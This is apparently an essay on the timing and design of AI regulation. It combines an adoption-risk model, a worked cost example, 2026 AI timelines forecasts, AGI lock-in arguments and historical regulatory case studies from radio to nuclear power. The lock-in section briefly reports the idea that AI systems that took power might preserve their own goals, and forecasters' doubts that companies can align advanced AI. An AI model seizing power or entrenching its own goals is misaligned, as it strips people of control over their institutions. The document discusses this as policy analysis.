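*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, disaster strikes at a random time, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of the industries using it cannot switch back.

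As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology would have about a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. After ten years without a disaster, they should put the chance that the technology is harmful at about 8 percent. An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back and the harm from being stuck with the technology.

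Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Less obviously, if a disaster would do great damage, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Its future benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them, while the damage from a disaster would grow as fast as the technology improves.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If that is not feasible, the government can still do some good by banning the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

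These conclusions depend on several assumptions. People in the model care only about average outcomes, not risk itself. A disaster is bad enough that every industry would want to switch back. Most importantly for the timing of regulation, people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, because people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. But if harms appear mainly through use, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues, slow adoption would also slow learning.

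The model is about how fast an economy should adopt a technology, not when a government should found a regulator. But its remedies depend on people who can judge which industries are most dangerous and notice when the risk has fallen. A government without such people could impose the ban but would not know when to lift it. In another model, the economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations, making companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance, which is closer to Dickinson's position.

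### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these considerations apply to a regulator. A government can found one now, or wait until a later period when everyone will know which design works. If it acts now, it has a one-in-two chance of choosing the wrong design. The units are arbitrary, and the other quantities are:

- b, the benefit the regulator brings immediately
- p, the later value of the practice it gains
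- h, the probability of a serious harm before a later regulator could open
- L, the size of that harm, which an early regulator would prevent
- s, the cost of replacing a wrong design
- m, the loss from keeping a wrong design

Once a wrong design comes to light, the government replaces it or keeps it, whichever is cheaper. Acting early is then better if:

b + p + hL > ½ × the smaller of s and m

In the table, b is 1, p is 2, h is 0.1 and m is 8 throughout.

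| Harm (L) | Replacement cost (s) | Gain from acting early | Expected cost of a wrong design | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | ½ × 8 = 4 | Act early |
| 5 | 12 | 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 | ½ × 8 = 4 | Wait |
| 20 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | ½ × 4 = 2 | Act early |
| 5 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 | ½ × 4 = 2 | Act early |

When replacement costs 12, the government is locked in. It keeps a wrong design even though it knows of a better one, because living with the mistake costs only 8. Raising the replacement cost further, or cutting it to 9, would not change the result, because the government would still choose not to replace the regulator. When the harm is 5, the replacement cost has to fall below 7 before acting early becomes the better choice.

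Practice matters about as much. If practice with today's AI were useless for later systems, p would be 0 and the gain in the top row would fall from 5 to 3, so the government should wait. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the numbers only show which disagreements could change the decision.

### What the example leaves out

The example's biggest omission is that the government may need a regulator to learn. It assumes that a government that waits will certainly choose the right design. Suppose that it would still choose wrongly a quarter of the time, because nobody had been watching the industry closely, and that the mistake would cost as much as one made early. When replacement costs 12, waiting then has an expected design cost of 2, so acting early adds only 2 instead of 4. Acting early becomes the better choice in every row. If the government learned nothing while it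 waited, its later design would be as likely to be wrong as an early one, and waiting would have no advantage.

The example includes only two choices, so it leaves out the kind of testing office that Winter and Bullock want. It also assumes that an early regulator always prevents the harm. If the regulator succeeded only a quarter of the time, the value of prevention in the top row would fall from 2 to 0.5, and the government should wait. A new regulator could easily be that ineffective, particularly if the dangerous model came from another country.

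Some of the quantities are also connected. If Pierson is right about increasing returns, p and s would rise together.

Governments do not always replace a bad design, even when replacing it would do less harm than keeping it. Suppose a regulator set up early has a 50% chance of having the wrong design, and a wrong design would cause a loss of 30 units if kept and 12 if replaced. A sensible government would replace it, so the expected loss from acting early would be 6. But if one chamber of the legislature benefits from the design and blocks the change, the expected loss is 15. McCubbins and colleagues' work on vetoes suggests that this could happen even if most legislators wanted to replace the design.

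### How much time there is to learn

Late in 2026, some forecasters thought that governments might have only about a year left to learn. The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier.

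Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Such AI would probably become transformative, though society might change more slowly than the technology.

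The main reason was a report from METR, the independent evaluator. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

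Outsiders can't easily check this evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and co-founder Sam McCandlish said that releasing it could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Mother Jones adds that even most people who worry about AI takeover think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

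Other observers doubt the shortest forecasts. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because real work is messier than a test with clear answers. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, so Naam and METR are largely describing different companies and could both be right.

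Short timelines can strengthen or weaken the case for an early regulator. They leave less time to learn by waiting, which lowers the option value of waiting, and they make the harm more likely to come before a later regulator opens. But they also leave an early regulator less time to practice. Suppose the probability of the harm in the worked example rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the value of practice falls from 2 to 0.5. If the harm is 20, acting early gains 1 + 0.5 + 6 = 7.5, well above the expected design cost of 4. If the regulator is too new to prevent the harm, the gain is only 1.5, which is less than the design cost, so founding it early is a mistake.

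Whether to wait therefore depends on how quickly a new body could do something useful. AISI was testing models within months, but Congress might need most of 2027 to pass a law creating a regulator. Lifland and colleagues think something faster is needed, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they are wrong and transformative AI is 20 years away, a government would have much more time either to learn before choosing a design or to let an early regulator practice.

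The forecasts changed quickly, which is a problem for a government that plans to wait for clearer evidence. Unlike an investor whose share option has a known expiry date, the government does not know how long it can postpone a regulator before the choice loses its value. thezvi warns against any plan that works only if the crucial events come after 2027, and equally against any plan that fails if they do. To meet both conditions, a regulator would have to be useful in its first year and still be able to correct its design over the following decade.

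### AI and permanent institutions

The worked example treats the loss from a bad design as limited, but some researchers think advanced AI could make institutions last far longer than any have so far. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly everything people can. The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

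Institutions have always changed, in part because people die and their successors want something else, officials reinterpret old rules, and rivals overthrow governments. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to prevent such change. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, then give it control over the police and armed forces. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. If later versions began to drift from their original goals, officials could reload the first version and compare them. MacAskill likens this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

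Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in more broadly than the sense that applies to electrical plugs. They count a feature of society as locked in once people can be much surer than before how it will turn out in the long run, even if nobody knows of a better arrangement and the feature keeps changing. MacAskill thinks events this century will probably settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be.

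A government could gain permanent control without first having technology that makes control permanent. If it secured its power for 10 years, it could use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Arrangements made before AGI could therefore matter a great deal if powerful people carried them over. In MacAskill's example, the American founders' liberal values could last indefinitely if the United States led the development of superintelligence and built those values into institutions that AI enforced.

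An AI regulator is much less important than a constitution, but an agency that decided who could train the most powerful models would be valuable to anyone who wanted to entrench their power. It might give a president control over who trains these models if it were badly designed, or stop a president or a company from acquiring that control if it were designed well. The possibility of permanent effects therefore raises the stakes, but it could favor either acting early or waiting. Suppose that in the top row of the table a wrong design also had a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent, at a loss of 1,000. The expected cost of acting early would rise from 4 to about 9, well above the gain of 5. But if an early regulator also removed a separate 1 percent chance of an equally large permanent loss, the gain would rise to 15, and acting early would be better.

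Critics of the general argument about lock-in say that history has always been in flux, so the effects of present choices will eventually fade. MacAskill replies that past flux does not guarantee future flux, just as a ball bouncing unpredictably around a roulette wheel still comes to rest in one slot. The comparison shows that flux can end, but not that it is likely to end soon. Holden Karnofsky had argued that transformative AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy".

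The mechanism also requires developers to give an AGI a goal it will reliably keep. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right and nobody solves the problem, a government could not trust AI to preserve its constitution. However, MacAskill notes that AI systems that took power might preserve their own goals.

Even if permanence is possible, a government in 2026 can hardly predict which features of its regulator would survive. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response, describes MacAskill's arguments as surprisingly robust but says that many attempts to improve the long-run future would probably have no effect. Founders could at least consider how a regulator's rules can change. An AGI that could enforce a licensing rule forever could presumably also enforce the rule's expiry every ten years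 unless the legislature renewed it.

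## Have the choices of early regulators lasted?

In the worked example, a government could replace a bad design at a fixed cost. Five cases give some idea of what makes up that cost: American radio licensing, the US law on toxic chemicals, Europe's rules for genetically modified crops, the American guidelines for gene-splicing research, and US nuclear regulation. In each, officials made choices about a technology that was new or changing quickly, and critics later found fault with those choices. Writers on regulation return to these cases because something went memorably wrong or unusually well, so the cases cannot show how often early choices last. They do show what kept particular choices in place and what eventually changed them.

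### Free radio licenses

In the early 1920s the US Commerce Department licensed radio stations under a law written for messages between ships and the shore. Courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the department had no real power to choose among applicants or assign them wavelengths (Moss and Fein, 2003, *Radio Regulation Revisited*). Stations then began to interfere with one another, and Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which set up the forerunner of today's Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The new commission gave free licenses to the applicants it thought would best serve the public interest, and held hearings to compare rivals.

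In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase suggested auctioning frequencies instead of keeping this system. He argued that lawmakers were wrong to think the government had to hand out frequencies because there were too few for everyone. Land is also scarce, and people buy and sell it. When he presented the idea to the FCC that year, the first question was whether it was "all a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

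The economist Thomas Hazlett later showed that the lawmakers of 1927 had known about property rights in radio. A court had created something close to such rights a few months earlier, when it ordered a newcomer to keep its broadcasts at least 50 kilocycles away from an established station's frequency. Hazlett thinks Congress rejected property rights because existing broadcasters wanted protection from competitors and politicians wanted influence over broadcasters. Moss and Fein agree that lawmakers understood the alternative, but take their stated reason for rejecting it seriously. Lawmakers saw radio as the most powerful political instrument ever invented and feared that a free market might put it in a few hands.

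If either account is right, ignorance was not the main problem, and Congress might have made the same choice even if it had waited ten years.

Proposals to charge for licenses began almost immediately. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) lists proposals from a bar association committee in 1927 and the radio commission itself in 1929, as well as a bill that passed the House in 1932. A law student named Leo Herzel proposed auctions in 1951, eight years before Coase. In the 1970s the FCC began charging fees, but the courts made it refund the money because Congress had never authorized the fees. From 1981 the FCC and the White House budget office asked for auctions almost every year, and Congress kept refusing.

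By then the commission was using the 1927 system to license mobile phone networks, which the system's founders had never imagined. The fear that a few owners would control political opinion had little to do with these networks. The commission had to award more than 1,400 licenses, and comparing every applicant at a hearing would have taken far too long, so Congress let it hold lotteries instead. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, many prepared with help from firms that mass-produced the paperwork, and Hazlett estimates that the contest probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion. Winners could sell their licenses, so the market decided who ended up with them anyway.

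Congress finally allowed auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten nationwide licenses, and winning bids totaled more than $20 billion by April 1996, although some bidders later went bankrupt. The economic argument had hardly changed since Coase, and Hazlett attributes the timing to politics. Broadcasters were exempt from the auctions, and they were in a poor position to object because they needed the FCC to implement a favorable cable television law they had just won. President Clinton wanted money to reduce the deficit and went to great lengths to please the Democratic committee chairmen who had blocked the idea. One of them, John Dingell, had denounced auctions on the House floor in 1991 but supported them two years later.

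The old arrangement survived where its defenders were strongest. When television went digital, Congress let existing stations have new licenses for free, though estimates of their value ranged from $12.5 billion to $70 billion. A Senate proposal to auction them lost 64 to 25, and a similar one in the House lost 408 to 16. In 1997 Congress extended auctions to most new commercial broadcasting licenses, but it did not make existing stations buy the licenses they already held.

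### The toxic chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was meant to let the United States identify dangerous chemicals before they spread. In 1971, President Nixon's environmental advisers had complained that existing laws dealt with pollutants one at a time in air or water, usually once the damage was visible (McLean 2020, *Three Years After*). The new law let the EPA restrict or ban any industrial chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk".

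In practice, the law made it very difficult to regulate chemicals already on sale. The EPA had to weigh the benefits of a restriction against its costs and choose the "least burdensome" one that would work. Before ordering a company to test a chemical, it had to find that the chemical might be dangerous. *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) points out that this often required the information the tests would have produced.

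The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how hard it was to regulate an existing chemical under the law. The agency began work on a rule in 1979 and banned most products containing asbestos ten years later. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck the ban down. The judges accepted that the EPA could use the law against asbestos, but objected that it had seriously compared only a complete ban and no further action. They said it should also have worked out the costs and benefits of steps in between, such as warning labels. The court added that some substitutes for asbestos might cause cancer. According to McLean, the EPA did not complete another rule on an existing chemical under this part of the law until 2019.

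In *EPA's Efforts To Identify and Control Harmful Chemicals in Use* (1984), GAO suggested ways for Congress to get more chemicals reviewed. It criticized the statute more directly in *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), saying the legal standards were so high that they usually discouraged the EPA from using its powers. The EPA had regulated nine chemicals in almost 18 years. It had reviewed the risks of about 2 percent of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it started, and was reviewing about 100 more a year. At that rate, it would have needed 160 years to review the roughly 16,000 chemicals it considered potentially worrying. Marrapese and colleagues count only final, enforceable rules on existing chemicals, and find one in the law's first 40 years.

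Congress deliberately made restrictions hard to impose, so this was not mainly a failure of foresight. A Senate committee named asbestos, lead and PCBs (a group of toxic industrial chemicals) as dangers in 1976, and even Nixon's original proposal had required the EPA to weigh a chemical's benefits against its harm. Congress could not have known exactly how a court would read "least burdensome" 15 years later. But more years of chemical research before 1976 would not have removed the industry's reasons for wanting restrictions to be hard to impose.

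The EPA did gain practice, mostly in the work that the law made easiest. It reviewed thousands of new chemicals before companies could sell them, usually with little test data, and became used to predicting a chemical's effects from those of similar molecules. GAO reported that such predictions were not always accurate when a 1993 study checked them against test results from Europe. The EPA got much less practice restricting products that companies were already making money from.

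In 2005, chemical manufacturers still denied that the law needed changing. Their position shifted as states passed their own chemical laws and retailers dropped products that worried customers. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, describes a confusing patchwork of rules and declining public confidence in the EPA. Companies now had a reason to want a stronger federal law, since it could override some state rules. Senator Frank Lautenberg had introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses by 2012, and after he died in 2013, a Republican and a Democrat continued the effort. The reform passed the House in 2016 by 403 votes to 12.

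The 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act removed the "least burdensome" test and barred the EPA from considering costs when judging whether a chemical is too risky, though the agency can still consider them when deciding how to deal with the risk. They also set deadlines and required the EPA to be evaluating at least 20 chemicals at any time. Marrapese and colleagues count ten existing chemicals regulated since then, compared with one before. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only kind the country still imported, 35 years after its first attempt. But part of the new system remains unsettled, since in 2025 the EPA proposed reversing several decisions it had made a year earlier about how to evaluate risks.

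### Europe's definition of a modified plant

How European law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) treats a plant depends more on how a breeder made it than on its traits. Under a definition from 1990, an organism is genetically modified if someone altered its genes in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. The law exempted mutagenesis, which at the time meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping any useful mutations. The EU replaced the law in 2001 but kept the definition and the exemption.

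Breeders then developed ways to change a gene at a chosen point, sometimes without adding any foreign DNA. It was unclear whether these methods counted as exempt mutagenesis. The European Commission set up an expert group in 2007 to decide, and the group discussed eight techniques. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, the expert group ended divided and left the Commission with no clear plan. The law required a detection method for every GMO, but Lusser, Parisi and colleagues (2011) reported in *New plant breeding techniques* that for most of the techniques no laboratory test could prove that a breeder had used them, because the same changes could arise naturally or through ordinary breeding.

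In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GMO rules covered new methods such as gene editing, because the exemption applied only to methods with a long safety record (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). A breeder could therefore avoid the rules by producing a mutation with radiation, but not by producing the identical mutation with gene editing.

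Many plant scientists saw this as absurd, but some farmers' and campaign groups did not think the law was flawed. European Coordination Via Campesina's *Decision of the European Court of Justice on new GMOs* (2018), a statement from small farmers' groups, called the ruling a historic victory. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, published the argument that exempting the new techniques from risk assessment would abandon the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about harm is a reason for caution.

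The Commission concluded in 2021 that the law was not fit for these plants and proposed a replacement in 2023. Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it on 17 June 2026. It entered into force the following month, but the Commission says it will not apply until July 2028, so the old rules still cover gene-edited crops. The EU will have taken 21 years to get from the expert group to that date: 11 to find out what its law meant, three to decide that the result was unsatisfactory, five to change the law and two to prepare to apply the new one.

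The change leaves most of the old system in place. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Plants with small changes that could have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding are exempt from the GMO rules, unless the editing was meant to make them tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide. Plants with more complex changes still need authorization, as do plants with genes from species they could not breed with. Edited animals and microorganisms stay under the old law because less is known about them. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) adds that organic farmers may not use edited plants from either category.

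Of the five cases, this one best fits the worry about acting in ignorance, because nobody writing a definition in 1990 could have described gene editing. But legislators in 2001 had 11 more years of science and still repeated the old wording, so the later knowledge didn't help until someone was willing to use it.

### The gene-splicing guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying the wrong gene might escape from a laboratory and cause an epidemic. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause on certain experiments, and the following year scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss safeguards. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on that discussion.

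The guidelines sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be, with requirements ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities like those for deadly viruses. Riskier work also required bacteria that researchers had weakened so that they would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned a few kinds of experiment. Its main sanction was to withdraw a laboratory's funding, so the rules did not bind private companies, though many said they would follow them.

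Nobody had observed any of the feared harms, and the categories rested on informed guesses. Better evidence came as early as June 1977, when specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes researchers put into it. NIH published looser guidelines in December 1978 and relaxed them several more times. By the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only simple precautions.

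Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to put NIH's controls into law, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to run them. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed. If one had passed, NIH could not have relaxed the controls on its own in 1978.

The fast correction also had limits. NIH at first prohibited the release of modified organisms outdoors. When it later approved a field trial of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, a federal judge blocked the trial in 1984 because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. The ruling rested on the National Environmental Policy Act, a statute that NIH could not rewrite. The committee that advised NIH on the guidelines outlasted most of the restrictions and took up human gene therapy.

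### From the Atomic Energy Commission to the new reactor rules

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. The conflict between these duties was obvious by 1956. That year the AEC let a group of companies start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted that anyone had shown the reactor could run safely there. Members of Congress protested and labor unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Five years later the reactor partly melted down, without harming the public.

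Congress split the AEC in October 1974, after years of growing public distrust. One new agency took over research and development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. The split removed the organizational conflict of interest, but the NRC opened three months later with the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules, so the technical requirements changed little.

Many of those requirements assumed a light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water. This type became dominant partly by accident. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, cites research showing that heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer. But the US Navy developed light-water reactors for its submarines, and companies built on that work to generate electricity. As regulators wrote more detailed rules for the reactors they knew, a company with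 a gas-cooled or molten-salt design had to seek exemptions from requirements for equipment its reactor would not contain. NRC staff had sketched rules for any type of reactor by 2007, and in 2019 Congress ordered the commission to finish such rules by the end of 2027.

Other recent reforms go further. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to change its mission statement to include efficient licensing that does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to complete a full revision of its rules by November 2026. It also directed the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk.

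People who support these changes note that the NRC did not authorize construction of any new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. To explain this, others give more weight to cheap natural gas, slower growth in demand for electricity and the industry's own cost overruns. They also worry that an order from a president who wants more reactors weakens the independence that Congress tried to secure in 1974. Part of the complaint now is that the NRC, which replaced a regulator that critics considered too close to the industry, has been too indifferent to whether anyone builds a reactor.

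### Comparing the delays

The table shows the time between an early, specific criticism of each choice and the main correction. Nuclear power has two rows because Congress dealt with the double role and the reactor rules separately.

| Early choice | Made | Early criticism | Main correction | Delay | Location of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free radio licenses | 1927 | 1951 (first auction proposal) | 1993 | 42 years | Statute |
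| Tests for restricting existing chemicals | 1976 | 1994 (GAO report) | 2016 | 22 years | Statute |
| EU definition of a GMO | 1990 | 2007 (expert group) | 2026, applying from 2028 | 19 to 21 years | Statute |
| Gene-splicing safeguards | 1976 | 1977 (Falmouth meeting) | 1978 | Under 2 years | Funding agency's guidelines |
| AEC's double role | 1954 | 1956 (Detroit reactor) | 1974 | 18 years | Regulator |
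| Reactor rules based on light water | 1950s onward | 2007 (NRC staff proposal) | Due by end of 2027 | Up to 20 years | Regulator's rules |

The starting dates are debatable. The radio delay would be 66 years if counted from the first proposal for license fees. Someone who accepts Moss and Fein's defense of free broadcasting licenses might count only from the first mobile phone licenses in the early 1980s, which would make it little more than ten years. Starting with GAO's 1984 report would add a decade to the delay for chemicals.

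These differences matter because a long delay can mean either that people agree a rule is bad but cannot change it, or that they still disagree about whether it is bad. Only the first is lock-in as defined at the start. Much of the European delay was of the second kind, as was much of the argument about chemicals before the manufacturers changed their minds. Once the groups able to block a reform had accepted it, the law changed more quickly. The EU needed about five years after the Commission's 2021 study, and American chemical companies went from denying the problem in 2005 to supporting a new law within 11 years. Radio comes closest to lock-in, at least for mobile phones, because Congress kept refusing the auctions that the regulator and several presidents wanted.

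In three of the cases, the people applying the law were among those who saw the problem. The FCC asked for auctions, EPA officials told GAO that changes to the statute could help them control harmful chemicals, and the European Commission's own study found its law unsuitable. Abolishing these bodies would not have corrected the statutes, and might have removed some of the best-informed critics. This counts in favor of early regulators, since staff who work with a bad law every day learn where it fails. However, the FCC's experience shows that this knowledge can achieve little when the legislature likes the law.

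The AEC was different because its structure was the problem. Congress could correct that by splitting the agency, but the rules and habits the NRC inherited took much longer to change.

### Why the gene-splicing rules changed quickly

The most obvious advantage of the 1976 guidelines was that NIH could amend them without a vote in Congress. It had to consult its advisers and the public, but it did not need a congressional majority or the president's approval. This comparison between guidelines and legislation is better than most because the bills that failed in 1977 show how Congress would have regulated the same technology at the same time.

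The laboratory containment rules were guidelines rather than a statute, but that alone does not explain why they were relaxed so quickly. California's furniture flammability test was also an agency document, and it lasted almost four decades. By the time the health effects of flame retardants were clear, chemical companies were selling large quantities of them because of the test. In 1978, by contrast, hardly anyone made money from strict laboratory containment. Some universities had paid for special facilities, but the scientists who used them were mostly glad to need them less often.

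The evidence was also unusually easy to get. Researchers could feed modified bacteria to animals and see whether the bacteria survived, and within a few years many laboratories had worked with modified bacteria without an epidemic. By contrast, asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, and nobody can run an experiment to find out how radio would have developed under a different law.

Finally, the people who wanted looser rules were well organized and had close ties to NIH. Biologists advised the agency, depended on it for money and had proposed the original safeguards themselves. They were largely right about the risk, but the same ties could have helped them remove a rule that was needed. If the experiments had proved more dangerous than expected, NIH could formally have tightened its guidelines just as easily, but scientists would have resisted, and it had no authority over companies it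 didn't fund. The arrangement might therefore have worked much less well for tightening rules than for loosening them.

### What a fair sample would look like

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often an early choice lasts too long, because historians seldom write about rules that officials corrected within a few months or that worked well from the start. The gene-splicing guidelines are an exception because the Asilomar meeting became famous. Four of the five cases are also American, and passing a law is unusually difficult in the US Congress.

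A fair study would list regulators at their founding, as Lewis did with federal agencies, rather than select them after their fate was known. It might include every body that a group of countries created for a new technology over a century. Researchers would record each body's main founding choices before looking at the outcomes, then follow each choice until it changed or the study ended. Choices still in force at the end would be recorded as having lasted at least that long. Leaving them out would make corrections look faster than they are, and treating them all as permanent would make lock-in look more common than it is.

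The hardest part of the study would be deciding what counts as a flaw. Hazlett disagrees with Moss and Fein about the Radio Act, even though they have read many of the same documents. Several raters could independently assess each choice, using only what people knew at particular dates, and the study could report how often they agreed.

Even with a complete record of early regulators, the study would still need to examine technologies that governments left alone for a long time, to see whether the rules they eventually wrote were better and how much harm occurred first. Asbestos would be a good candidate, since companies had been selling it for about a century when the EPA tried to ban it.

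### What made switching expensive

The main difficulty in these cases was winning over the people who benefited from the old arrangement, or finding a moment when they could not resist. Broadcasters, for example, kept their free licenses, and chemical companies gained protection from some state laws. Paying for new offices, training and equipment was a small part of the difficulty. Congress turned down auctions for decades, even though they eventually brought the government a large profit. Radio licensing resembled the variation on the worked example in which one chamber of the legislature blocks the change.

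Reformers often made changes easier to pass by applying the new rules only to newcomers. The auctions covered new licenses but not renewals, and Europe's reform created a separate path for edited plants without reopening the argument about older GMOs. This approach can leave the original problem in place. The 1976 chemicals law required reviews of new products but let 62,000 existing ones stay on sale, and those caused much of the trouble over the next 40 years. Exempting existing products might do less damage in AI, where companies replace their models every few months, but anyone who has downloaded a dangerous model can keep using it.

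Expertise was less of an obstacle to change than Pierson's theory of increasing returns might suggest. The NRC kept the AEC's safety staff, and the EPA remained in charge of chemicals under the 2016 law, so neither change required the government to train a new workforce first. The light-water rules fit the theory better. Decades of experience with one kind of reactor made every other kind slower and more expensive to license, even after the regulator had recognized the problem. How hard it is to change course may therefore depend more on what a regulator has experience with than on how many years of experience it has.

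If a government made a mistake when founding an AI regulator, how hard it would be to correct would depend heavily on where the mistake was written down and who came to profit from it. An agency could change a testing method in its guidance within a year or two if no business depended on it. A statutory definition that protected large companies from smaller rivals could last for decades, even if the regulator itself asked the legislature to remove it.

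## How far AI rules written since 2021 have changed

In *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care*, MathiasKB expected few major changes to the AI Act once it had passed, unless AI visibly upended society. The Act became law in 2024, and the EU amended it two years later. It therefore looks easier to change than MathiasKB expected, although the amendments kept most of the 2021 design. They also didn't change a computing threshold that experts and several governments had asked the Commission to update.

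### From narrow uses to general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by its intended use. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for others in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control. This suited most of the AI that companies were selling. A program that scores job applicants has one task, so an inspector can check whether it does that task fairly. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, call such systems predictive AI and argue that they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency because they all help someone make a decision. A generative model can also score applicants, but the same model can write children's stories or computer code, which raise quite different concerns.

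A section on general-purpose systems, added to the draft EU AI Act in late 2021, imposed few requirements on their developers. A company that adapted such a system for a high-risk use would have had to meet the Act's requirements. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament pressed for obligations on the developers of the underlying models, while France, Germany and Italy preferred self-regulation. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. It requires every developer of such a model to document it and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

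ChatGPT was the kind of visible change MathiasKB had in mind, but it came while the Act was still a draft. Lawmakers responded by layering, adding a chapter about models while keeping the list of uses. The eight areas from 2021 are still in the Act, in the same order.

The list's survival doesn't prove it is out of date. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects, as the original draft did. They think rules for generative models as a class tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the only features all the models share are technical ones such as size and computing power. If they are right, the newer part of the Act has the weaker design.

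### The Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months after the Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025. The original Act had taken more than three years. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls these the first formal amendments since the Act's adoption. Lawmakers had a strong reason to hurry because the requirements for high-risk systems in the eight areas were due to apply on 2 August.

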